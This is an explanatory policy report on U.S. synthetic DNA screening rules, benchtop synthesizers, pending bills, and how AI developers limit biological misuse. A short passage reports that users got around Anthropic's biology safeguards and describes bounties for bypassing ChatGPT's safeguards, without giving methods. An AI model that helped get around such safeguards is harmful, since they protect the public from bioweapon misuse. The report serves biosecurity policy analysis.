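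All this guidance was voluntary because the government lacked the power to make it mandatory. *Frequently Asked Questions*, a page from the HHS office for preparedness (ASPR), states that the government has no authority over the sale, use or transfer of most synthetic DNA or of benchtop machines. The main exception, regulated by the Federal Select Agent Program, is DNA that can itself produce an infectious virus or an active toxin on the select agent list.

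Biden's order got around this problem by using research grants. OSTP's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) encouraged suppliers to adopt "comprehensive, scalable, and verifiable screening mechanisms", and funding agencies would require grant recipients to buy only from suppliers that followed it. In a guide for suppliers, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) lists six things they had to do:

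- state that they were following the framework
- screen orders for sequences of concern
- check that customers ordering such sequences had a legitimate purpose
- report orders that might be illegitimate
- keep records
- protect their computer systems and information

The first of these was the weak point, because the framework depended mainly on the supplier's word. A supplier could post its statement on a public website, or give it to the customer and the funding agency. The supplier could lie, but one with poor screening software could also state in good faith that it was following the framework and still miss a dangerous order.

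The requirement to buy from these suppliers began on April 26, 2025. Nine days later, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which gave OSTP until August 3 to revise or replace the framework. ASPR added a notice about the coming change to its page on the *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. Laboratories then had rules that the government had promised to change. In a June 2026 letter, the Office of Senator Ossoff (2026) noted that more than 400 days had passed since the order and asked OSTP whether a new framework existed. The replacement came on November 5, 2026, 15 months after the deadline.

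### What happens to an order under the 2026 policy

The new rules are the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, or NSTM-6. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) describes them in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* (2026). CITI Program, which trains researchers in compliance, gives more detail on the agencies' roles in *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*.

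Suppose a vaccine researcher with a federal grant needs part of a virus's genome. Once the policy is in full force, the researcher will have to order it from an "Adherent Supplier", a company that meets federal requirements. HHS, working with the Department of Agriculture, will publish a list of these suppliers, so the researcher will no longer have to rely on a statement from the company.

The supplier must verify the customer's identity and send any order of 50 or more nucleotides (letters of DNA or RNA) to a screener that NIST has verified. The screener checks the sequence using NIST's standards, which include an official list of sequences of concern and an algorithm for recognizing them.

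If the screener flags the order, it reports this directly to federal authorities such as the FBI. The supplier must separately report any concern it can't resolve. In this example the order might well be innocent, because someone developing a vaccine against a dangerous virus has good reason to order part of it. NIST will standardize the deadlines and procedures for these reports.

After that, the supplier must keep the screening records and its exchanges with the customer for at least eight years. The longer period could help investigators, who may not suspect anything until well after delivery.

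According to CITI Program, manufacturers, sellers and outside vendors can meet these requirements jointly. This should help small suppliers that have no screening staff. Hopkins wants to expand the American industry that screens orders for suppliers.

The table compares the policy with the framework it replaces. The figures for length and records in the 2024 column come from instructions Rutgers University gave its researchers.

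| | 2024 framework | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Who vouches for the screening | Mainly the supplier | NIST verifies screeners, and HHS lists suppliers |
| Shortest order a supplier must screen | 200 nucleotides, falling to 50 in October 2026 | 50 nucleotides |
| Who reports suspicious orders | Suppliers | Suppliers and screeners |
| How long suppliers keep records | At least 3 years | At least 8 years |
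| Benchtop synthesizers | Rules on their sale | Rules on their sale, and the machine must refuse unauthorized jobs |

Drew Endy of Stanford University considers the change from voluntary to verified screening real progress, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese news article based on reporting by *Science*. Esvelt told *Science* that the policy deserves credit as a start and will make DNA harder to misuse. But he finds some of its key terms unclear and cites the 50-nucleotide minimum as one of its limits.

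That minimum isn't stricter than the old framework's final figure, which would have applied from October 13, 2026. The main improvement is that someone other than the supplier now checks whether the screening works.

### False alarms

A lower minimum length brings more orders under screening, but it can produce more false alarms. Two unrelated 50-letter sequences will almost never match by chance, because there are about 10^30 possible sequences of that length. But related organisms inherit many of the same sequences from a common ancestor, so a short stretch from a dangerous bacterium may also occur in a harmless relative. The shorter the match, the less certain a screener can be about where the sequence came from.

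Even a low rate of false alarms matters because almost every customer is harmless. Suppose, with invented figures, that suppliers receive a million orders a year and ten come from people who mean harm. A screener flags nine of the ten, along with 1 percent of the harmless orders, some by mistake and some because a scientist has a good reason to want the sequence. Of the roughly 10,000 flagged orders, about one in 1,100 is a real threat. If the screener flagged only 0.1 percent of harmless orders, there would be about 1,000 flags, and about one in 112 would be a real threat.

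This is why the identity check matters as much as the software. Even when the software identifies a dangerous sequence, someone still has to judge whether the customer should have it. Edward You, who helped write the 2010 guidance, regrets that officials made much less progress on understanding customers than on recognizing sequences. Since screeners will now report flags directly to the government, frequent false alarms would also take up investigators' time.

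Too many delays could turn scientists against screening. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out four goals for 2030 on behalf of Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder. One is for genetic material to remain cheap and easy to get for legitimate customers.

### Machines that make DNA in the laboratory

A benchtop synthesizer can produce DNA without anyone placing an order, so a DNA supplier's checks don't cover what it makes. The 2024 framework dealt with this only when someone bought the machine. The seller could check that the buyer was a real laboratory, but nobody then had to check what the laboratory made.

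Under the 2026 policy, the machine itself must block any job that a verified screener has not authorized, so each job gets much the same check as DNA ordered by mail. Some laboratories need to work without an internet connection, and the policy allows limited offline use under conditions that NIST has verified.

The requirement applies to new machines. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University is concerned about the many synthesizers that laboratories already own, according to 王. The policy encourages but doesn't require manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy back old machines. Coverage should improve as laboratories replace their equipment. The pace depends on how long the machines last and how generous the manufacturers' offers are.

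### Penalties, agencies and dates

Recipients of federal money who break the rules face the penalties that Executive Order 14292 set, including up to five years without funding and claims under the False Claims Act. One researcher's violation may count against the whole institution. A supplier mainly risks losing business, because a company that isn't on the HHS list can't sell to federally funded laboratories.

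These penalties are severe for what could be one student's purchasing mistake. They give universities a strong reason to control orders centrally, and Esvelt expects the policy to create a lot of work for biosafety staff at research institutions. A large university can probably manage this by restricting its purchasing system to listed suppliers, but a small college may find it harder.

NIST has the largest role in running the system. It writes the standards, verifies the screeners, and maintains the official list and algorithm. It will also red-team screeners and suppliers to test whether they catch what they should. HHS and the Department of Agriculture decide which suppliers appear on the list, and the FBI and other authorities receive the reports. The agencies that fund research enforce the purchasing rule through their grants.

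The government will phase in the 2026 policy's requirements over 340 days, so they will take full effect around October 11, 2027, almost four years after Biden's order first called for a framework. A phased start is unavoidable because laboratories can't comply until there are listed suppliers, and suppliers can't qualify until there are verified screeners.

### Customers and suppliers outside the rule

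The most serious criticism is that the policy binds only people and organizations that receive federal life sciences funding. Private companies, privately funded laboratories and individuals can still buy from any supplier. NTI quotes a line about implementing the policy in a way that "encourages its applicability to all synthetic nucleic acid orders", but finds no mechanism that would make this happen.

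This leaves out some of the buyers the government knows least about. An individual buying DNA privately may have no employer, biosafety committee or funding agency to ask questions, whereas a university scientist with a federal grant has all three.

The policy could still affect orders beyond those it covers. A supplier that serves both federally funded and private customers might screen everyone to avoid running two systems. Esvelt hopes companies will do this, since it would make it harder for a skilled person acting alone to get dangerous DNA. Institutions can also go further than the government requires. Texas A&M's *Guidance on Purchasing of Synthetic Nucleic Acids or Synthesis Equipment* (2025) applied the 2024 framework to all the university's life sciences research, whoever paid for it, including work the university supported abroad.

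NTI accepts that many suppliers may screen all their customers but points out that nothing requires them to. A company that sells only to private customers has little reason to pay for screening. The objection is fair, and the rule will probably have the most influence on suppliers that already screen and the least on those that compete by avoiding the cost.

Sentinel Bio's goals suggest what good coverage might look like. Monrad and colleagues want more than 80 percent of companies that sell synthetic DNA or benchtop machines to screen both orders and customers by 2030. They also want 90 percent of suppliers to identify sequences of concern correctly in realistic tests. If the second figure refers to suppliers that screen, just meeting both goals would mean that about 72 percent of companies screened accurately, because the two rates multiply. Even excellent software therefore can't make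 up for suppliers that don't use it. The share of orders screened accurately could be much higher than 72 percent, because many of the largest companies already screen.

Gronvall also points out that screening covers only synthesized DNA, and scientists have many ways to alter DNA without making it from scratch. Other parts of the policy on biological research may cover some of that work, but again mainly when it is federally funded. Gronvall considers screening necessary but only one measure among many, and wants more spending on vaccines, hospital readiness and other preparations that would help in any pandemic, natural or deliberate.

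Because compliance costs money, large suppliers could also shape the rules to suit themselves and keep out smaller competitors, a problem known as regulatory capture. Hopkins lists it among the main challenges. AEI argues that uniform standards would help prevent it, which is plausible if a new company can pass a public test on the same terms as an established one. The public list of suppliers would then help small companies too, because customers wouldn't have to judge a supplier by its size or reputation.

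### Britain, the European Union and foreign suppliers

The policy applies only within the United States, as Gronvall points out, but DNA companies sell across borders. Britain has relied on its *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers*, which aims to address deliberate and accidental misuse while supporting legitimate research. Unlike the American policy, it doesn't make grant recipients liable for large penalties. The European Commission has gone further by including screening in a proposed biotechnology law, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation reported in January (ARI 2026). A law could cover privately funded customers, whom the American policy leaves out, but the European Parliament and the member states would have to agree to it first. New Zealand is also working on screening.

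American rules may influence suppliers abroad without any treaty. A foreign company that wants to sell to federally funded American laboratories will presumably have to qualify as an Adherent Supplier, and it might then use the same screening system for all its customers. Hopkins thinks the economic incentive of access to the American market may spread screening in this way. She recommends aligning the American requirements with international technical standards, so that a supplier doesn't need a different system for each country. The requirements would do little about a foreign supplier with no American customers.

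### Whether NIST can do the work

Nearly every part of the system depends on NIST, whose duties under the policy are "subject to the availability of funding". Endy worries that NIST has a lot to do in a short time without assured funding.

A shortage would matter more here than in most programs, because each step depends on the one before it. If NIST finished its standards late, it couldn't verify screeners on time, and suppliers would have no verified screeners to send their orders to. The government would have to postpone the purchasing rule or let laboratories use suppliers whose screening hadn't been verified. OSTP's 15-month delay in writing the policy is a reason to take this possibility seriously.

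NIST, however, already has a program on *Biosecurity for Synthetic Nucleic Acid Sequences*, and Hopkins says its benchmarks for screening systems are maturing. The most urgent task is to verify a few good screeners, since one screener can serve many suppliers. Red-teaming every supplier could come later.

NIST will also have to decide how much to publish about its tests. Laboratories and legislators need to know whether screening works. But Monrad and colleagues want policies and disclosures to leave enough uncertainty that someone with bad intentions can't easily tell which suppliers have weaker checks. Publishing the overall results and giving the details only to the suppliers and the government would mostly meet both needs.

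### Keeping up with AI-designed sequences

Screening software traditionally compares an order with sequences from known pathogens and toxins. This suits natural organisms, because close relatives have similar DNA. But biological design tools can propose a molecule that does the same job as a known one with a less familiar sequence, which the comparison is less likely to catch. This weakness could grow as the tools improve.

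The size of the gap today is uncertain. Many AI designs don't work, and the best-known ones that do are fairly similar to natural ones. The bacteriophages that the Stanford and Arc Institute researchers produced were more than 90 percent similar to known ones. If designs based on more dangerous viruses were equally close to their natural relatives, a comparison with known sequences would probably still flag them. More original designs would be harder to recognize, but they are also currently less likely to work.

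The 2026 policy makes it easier to respond to improvements in design tools, because NIST maintains the list and the algorithm centrally. When NIST improves them, every verified screener can adopt the same change. Under the 2024 framework, each supplier could decide how good its software needed to be. NTI wants NIST to test screeners specifically against AI-designed sequences, which seems essential because a screener could do very well on natural pathogens and much worse on new designs.

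AI developers could also mark their tools' designs. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes SynthID Bio, a Google DeepMind project that puts a watermark in AI-generated proteins without making them work less well. A supplier that detected the mark would know the design came from a participating tool, which could help it decide how closely to look at the order. The project is still a proof of concept. A watermark also covers only tools whose developers choose to add it, and it doesn't show whether a design is harmful.

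The policy calls for a review at least every four years, which is slow for this subject. The National Academies found in March 2025 that no AI tool could design a virus from scratch. The bacteriophage results, which some people regard as a counterexample, came six months later. NIST will have to update its list and algorithm far more often than the White House reviews the policy.

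## Are executive orders and voluntary commitments enough without a statute?

The DNA screening policy depends on an executive order, and most safeguards on AI models depend on the companies that build them. Congress has passed no law requiring either. Most critics see some use in these measures but complain that they cover too few people, and that a new president could drop the screening policy or a company short of customers could drop its safeguards.

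### The case for acting without Congress

An executive order can start work at once. OSTP published the first DNA screening framework six months after President Biden asked for one. Congress is slower, even with modest bills. The House took almost 15 months to pass H.R. 3029, a bill on screening standards, according to BillTrack50's *Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act* (2025).

Guidance and orders are also easier to correct than a statute. Epstein and colleagues recount that in 2007 a federal working group chose voluntary guidelines for made-to-order DNA. Officials could update the guidelines as the science changed, and the government wouldn't have to create a new regulatory system.

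A statute can cause problems if its definitions are too broad. In 2004 Congress made it a crime to acquire or make the smallpox virus without permission, with a minimum sentence of 25 years. The law defined the virus so broadly that it arguably included the one used in the smallpox vaccine, and DNA companies worried that filling an ordinary order could involve them in a serious felony. A federal advisory board recommended repeal in 2006, but the offense was still in the U.S. Code nearly two decades later.

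Companies have their own reasons to prevent misuse. A developer or DNA supplier whose product helped someone kill thousands of people would face lawsuits and might go out of business. Pressure within an industry can also keep standards up. Epstein and colleagues describe how, in 2009, two large DNA manufacturers proposed cheaper screening that left out human review. Critics objected that many firms already did better, and the manufacturers withdrew the plan within a few months.

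A company can't lose more than it is worth. Suppose a company worth $100 billion has a model that could contribute to an attack that does $1 trillion of damage. A safeguard that cuts the annual chance of that attack by 1 in 10,000 is worth $100 million a year to society, but at most $10 million a year to the company's shareholders. If the safeguard costs $30 million a year, the company has a financial reason to skip it. Its managers may pay for it anyway, but a law would require them to.

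### How companies limit misuse

Developers train their chatbots to refuse dangerous requests. The models sometimes answer anyway, so several companies also use automated filters, which are separate programs that check requests and answers and can block either. Companies can also close the accounts of people who break the rules.

These restrictions hinder legitimate research, so some developers give vetted scientists more access than the public. *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Owens, 2026) reports that Anthropic kept its most capable model's protein design and other research abilities out of general use. OpenAI has worked with the administration on Rosalind, a version of GPT for biodefense.

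Companies also pay outsiders to find weaknesses. OpenAI's latest competition offers up to $50,000 to anyone who finds a general way around ChatGPT's biological safeguards, according to the Congressional Research Service. The prize encourages people to report a flaw to the company, which can fix it before someone uses it to cause harm.

In September 2026 Anthropic reported that some working scientists had got around its safeguards, though it did not "assert that they intended harm". Its latest models have stronger restrictions on risky biological research, according to Ortutay's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026).

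The main advantage and main weakness of all these safeguards is that companies can adjust them quickly. When Anthropic loosened Fable 5's biology filters, the change was probably good for science. But Anthropic didn't need anyone's approval, and a company that loosened its filters just to win customers wouldn't need it either.

### What has happened to the federal measures

Critics of relying on executive action can point to several failures since January 2025, including President Trump's revocation of Biden's order, which ended the reporting duty on AI developers. ARI's *Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025) warns of "policy whiplash" between administrations. DNA suppliers have less reason to invest in screening if the next president may change the requirements.

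The new screening policy also came 15 months late. In June 2026, ASPR was still promising a replacement for the old framework. Many suppliers kept screening in the meantime, but Hopkins writes that the revocation of Biden's order had left the framework's status uncertain. She also reports that staff and budget cuts stalled important biosecurity work at HHS.

The White House also lost biosecurity staff. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration strengthens biosecurity against potential AI threats* summarizes an August 2026 *Washington Post* report that relied largely on three former officials. According to the report, a team focused on biological security had about 30 people by the end of Biden's term. The Trump administration cut the team, and at times nobody at the White House worked solely on biosecurity. The administration also closed the Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response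 Policy and a health security unit of the National Security Council.

The administration has since started to rebuild, reopening the pandemic office in the spring of 2026 after an Ebola outbreak began in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. In August it was starting an initiative involving its cybersecurity office and a senior health official. A White House official told the *Post* that the administration's commitment to AI and biological safety was "clear and ongoing", but the experts who spoke to the newspaper considered the reopening insufficient.

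The new policy also doesn't cover private buyers. According to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*, an estimated 25 percent of research on human pathogens in the United States has no federal funding. This estimate measures research rather than DNA orders, and it provides little information about individuals who buy DNA for themselves.

A statute would solve some of these problems better than others. It could cover private buyers, which an order based on grants can't do, and a president couldn't revoke it. It might also help with delays, because courts can sometimes force an agency to carry out a duty set by Congress, while executive orders usually state that they create no enforceable rights. But a statute doesn't guarantee that anyone will do the work, since the administration closed the pandemic office even though Congress had created it by law in 2022.

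### The open letter of June 2026

On June 3, 2026, a group of researchers, executives and former officials published a letter asking legislators to make DNA screening mandatory. Its main organizers were the Institute for Progress and the Foundation for American Innovation. More than 120 people have signed the letter.

The signatories include the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, and Meta's chief AI officer. Leaders of the DNA manufacturers Twist Bioscience and Ansa Biotechnologies also signed, as did Kevin Esvelt, Drew Endy and Jonas Sandbrink. So did Sayash Kapoor, who doubts that AI's effects on society will keep pace with its capabilities. People who disagree about AI could sign because support for screening "does not depend on any particular view of AI", as the letter puts it. The signatories accept that the evidence on present threats is "genuinely mixed".

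They ask that suppliers and makers of synthesis machines check both sequences and customers before shipping, and that suppliers keep records so investigators can trace a threat that got past the first check. The letter, which FAI reproduces in full, urges Congress to act "this session" and asks states to consider their own rules, based on existing federal and industry guidelines.

The DNA companies that signed were asking to be regulated, which is fairly strong evidence that they would accept it. The AI companies were asking for a law that would mostly bind others, so their support, though welcome, doesn't show that they would accept a similar law on their own models.

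### The bills in Congress

Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced S. 3741 on January 29, 2026. Hopkins describes it as the first bipartisan bill to require screening by the private sector. ARI presents it as an answer to the request for legislation in Trump's May 2025 order.

The U.S. Senate's bill, the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), would cover anyone who sells synthetic DNA or RNA to people in the United States, whoever pays for the order, and anyone who makes or resells synthesis machines. The secretary of commerce would have one year to write the rules and would then have to review them at least every two years, compared with every four under the current policy.

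NIST would develop the technical standards and evaluate screening methods. The Commerce Department would set up audits and test suppliers at random intervals by red-teaming them. A supplier that failed would have a grace period to fix the problem before losing its approved status. The bill also provides for a confidential system to help suppliers spot related orders placed with different companies.

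The attorney general could sue a supplier that broke the rules. An individual could owe up to $500,000 and a company up to $750,000, and a court could order the violation to stop. The bill doesn't specify whether those limits apply to each violation. The European Union's proposed biotechnology law would allow penalties of up to 5 percent of a company's annual worldwide revenue, according to Hopkins. The two maximums are the same for a company with annual revenue of $15 million, but for one with $300 million, the European maximum is $15 million, 20 times the American one. A large American supplier might fear losing customers more than the penalty, because the bill would bar anyone who receives federal funds from buying from a supplier that doesn't comply.

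S. 3741 does not explicitly require record-keeping or the reporting of suspicious orders to the FBI, both of which the executive policy requires. It gives NIST and the Commerce Department a lot of work without authorizing money for it. It would also replace only voluntary federal guidelines. The November policy binds grant recipients, so it might stay in force alongside the new law, leaving suppliers with two sets of federal rules.

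H.R. 10197 followed on August 31, 2026. Its stated purpose is to improve the security of DNA and RNA synthesis "in interstate and foreign commerce", according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026). NTI considers both bills bipartisan, finds strengths in each, and wants their sponsors to merge them. The combined law would cover every supplier, reseller and machine manufacturer, including sales to foreign customers. This would go further than S. 3741, which doesn't cover American suppliers that sell only abroad. NTI wants the Commerce Department to write the rules and NIST to test the screeners, including against AI-designed sequences.

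H.R. 3029, a weaker alternative, would authorize NIST to do measurement research and bring companies and government together to develop screening standards, but suppliers would not have to use them. The House Science Committee calls this "a proactive and balanced approach". The committee's chairman brought the bill to a vote by asking the House to suspend its rules, a faster procedure that needs a two-thirds majority (Congressional Record, *Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act*).

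| Bill | Introduced | Would screening be mandatory? | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| S. 3741 | January 29, 2026 | Yes, for suppliers selling to people in the United States | Senate Commerce Committee |
| H.R. 10197 | August 31, 2026 | NTI wants to merge it with S. 3741 into a mandatory system | House Energy and Commerce Committee |
| H.R. 3029 | April 28, 2025 | No | Passed the House; reached the Senate July 21, 2026 |

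Little time is left to pass any of the three bills. Those that haven't become law when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will expire and have to be reintroduced, so NTI is aiming for a law early in the next Congress. If one passed in March 2027 with the one-year deadline in S. 3741, the new rules would be due in March 2028, five months after the executive policy takes full effect. The law would mainly broaden coverage and make the rules permanent, and the country would still depend on the executive policy for the next year or so.

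### What OpenAI and Anthropic have proposed

These bills deal with synthetic DNA, so broad duties on AI developers would need separate legislation. The Congressional Research Service lists several bills on AI and biotechnology, including S. 3952, which would have NIST develop standards and evaluation tools for AI.

The Congressional Research Service summarizes two company frameworks published in 2026. OpenAI's, from May, describes how the company assesses and reduces risks from its own models. Anthropic's, from June, proposes what governments should require of every frontier developer.

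| | OpenAI, May 2026 | Anthropic, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What it is | A description of the company's own process | A proposal for government policy |
| Biological risk | Grouped with chemical, radiological and nuclear risks | Biological weapons as a separate category |
| Other risks | Cyber offense, harmful manipulation, loss of control | Cyber offense, loss of control, automated research and development |
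| Who checks the developer | The company assesses its own risks | Developers publish their findings and answer to a government agency |

Anthropic's framework would also require developers to test their models and reduce catastrophic risks. A second part covers how society could prepare for biological and cyber threats. The requirements on developers would address a weakness of voluntary commitments, since careful companies would no longer have to compete with rivals that spend less on safety. Anthropic would benefit from this because it already does much of what it wants the law to require. Other companies would have good reason to look closely at which tests the law required and how much they cost.

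### Triggers agreed in advance

Panjabi proposes deciding now what evidence would justify stronger action. He models this on how he handled a bird flu alert in 2023, when he worked at the White House. The virus had infected a father in Cambodia and killed his daughter. Officials had already agreed that sustained spread between people would signal an emergency. Panjabi checked data from nearby emergency rooms, found no unusual rise in cases, and advised against alerting the president.

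He wants similar triggers for AI, each tied to a specific response:

- If someone without advanced expertise uses AI to solve experimental problems that used to need an expert's judgment, independent evaluators should red-team models before release.
- If someone orders an AI-generated sequence of concern or runs it through an automated laboratory, biological design tools need watermarks and ways to trace their output.
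- If AI substantially reduces the hands-on experience needed for dangerous work, screening should expand at DNA suppliers, automated laboratories and benchtop machines.

Panjabi objects that the White House Accord lets companies decide when a risk is serious enough to act on. Triggers agreed in advance would make it harder to avoid acting, because a company or government would have to explain why it had ignored a sign it had already agreed was serious. They would also guard against overreaction, since a chatbot's answer to one alarming question would not count as a trigger.

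Some of the responses need to be in place before the triggers can work. A DNA supplier may be unable to tell that a sequence came from an AI tool unless the tool has already marked it. Likewise, independent testing is one of the most likely ways to discover that AI has replaced an expert's judgment. It would make more sense to start the testing and tracing now and reserve the triggers for more burdensome steps, such as delaying a release. "Substantially reduces" also needs to be defined with a number, or people will argue about whether the evidence meets it. An executive order could set up such a system, but a statute could require the agreed response even if the officials in office found it inconvenient.

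### Duties that already exist in states and the European Union

Some AI developers already have legal duties on biological risk under state law, but not under federal law. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, which include a model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state. New York enacted a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025.

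The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents. Developers that sign the act's voluntary code of practice must assess chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, among others.

These laws still let developers choose many of their own tests and limits. California's law also uses the same fixed threshold as Biden's order, 10^26 training operations, so it can miss capable models that took less computation to train. But California can penalize a developer for not following its published plan, which the White House can't do under the Accord.

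### Objections to legislation

The smallpox law and the 10^26 threshold support the objection that statutes go out of date. Hopkins raises this objection about DNA screening, because a fixed list of dangerous sequences could quickly become obsolete as AI tools produce new ones. The usual reply is to put the duty in the statute and leave the details to an agency. S. 3741 does this by letting the Commerce Department maintain the list and add new sequences provisionally through a fast procedure. ARI also wants Congress to include an update process in the law, so that agencies can respond to new technology without another statute. This is a good answer as long as the agency has enough staff to keep up.

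Others worry about the burden on research and business. S. 3741 would allow faster review for universities and other institutions with a good record, and would exempt clearly harmless products from customer checks. The Washington Examiner's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech* argues that a rule for everyone helps American companies, many of which already pay to screen. According to the Office of Senator Tom Cotton, the bill's supporters include Twist Bioscience, Integrated DNA Technologies and Ginkgo Bioworks. Another supporter, Aclid, sells screening software and would probably gain customers. Support from large suppliers doesn't show that small ones could afford to comply, so the bill's offer of technical help matters.

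A more technical objection is that the government could mandate screening before anyone can tell whether it works. Hopkins warns that companies might then comply without making anyone safer. She thinks reliable ways to test screening are now emerging at NIST. That is a reason to phase in the requirements as the tests become ready.

This objection is stronger against a law on AI models, because tests of biological risk are much less settled than DNA screening. A statute that banned the release of any model above a certain benchmark score would probably be a mistake. Requiring developers to report how they test their models and what they find would be safer, since it wouldn't depend on any single test being right. Biden's order had started to create such a requirement, and Congress could restore it with clearer legal authority than the Defense Production Act gave.

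Restrictions on biological data and design tools could also slow science. A 2026 RAND study, reported by Owens, recommends nine measures against AI-enabled attacks, including protecting some of the data and tools that drug developers use. Its lead author, Steph Guerra, favors large new projects to produce biological data, with access to the riskiest parts limited to legitimate scientists. Universities would need a fair way to decide who qualifies, especially for researchers without well-known employers.

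Finally, an American law can't reach every supplier. More than 700 companies worldwide are known to make synthetic DNA, and *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) finds that only a small fraction have screening that outsiders can identify. Some of the others may screen without announcing it. Hopkins estimates that American customers buy 30 to 40 percent of the world's synthetic DNA, and she thinks requirements for selling to them could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of global orders. That would be a large gain, but screening the other half would still depend on foreign governments and the suppliers themselves.
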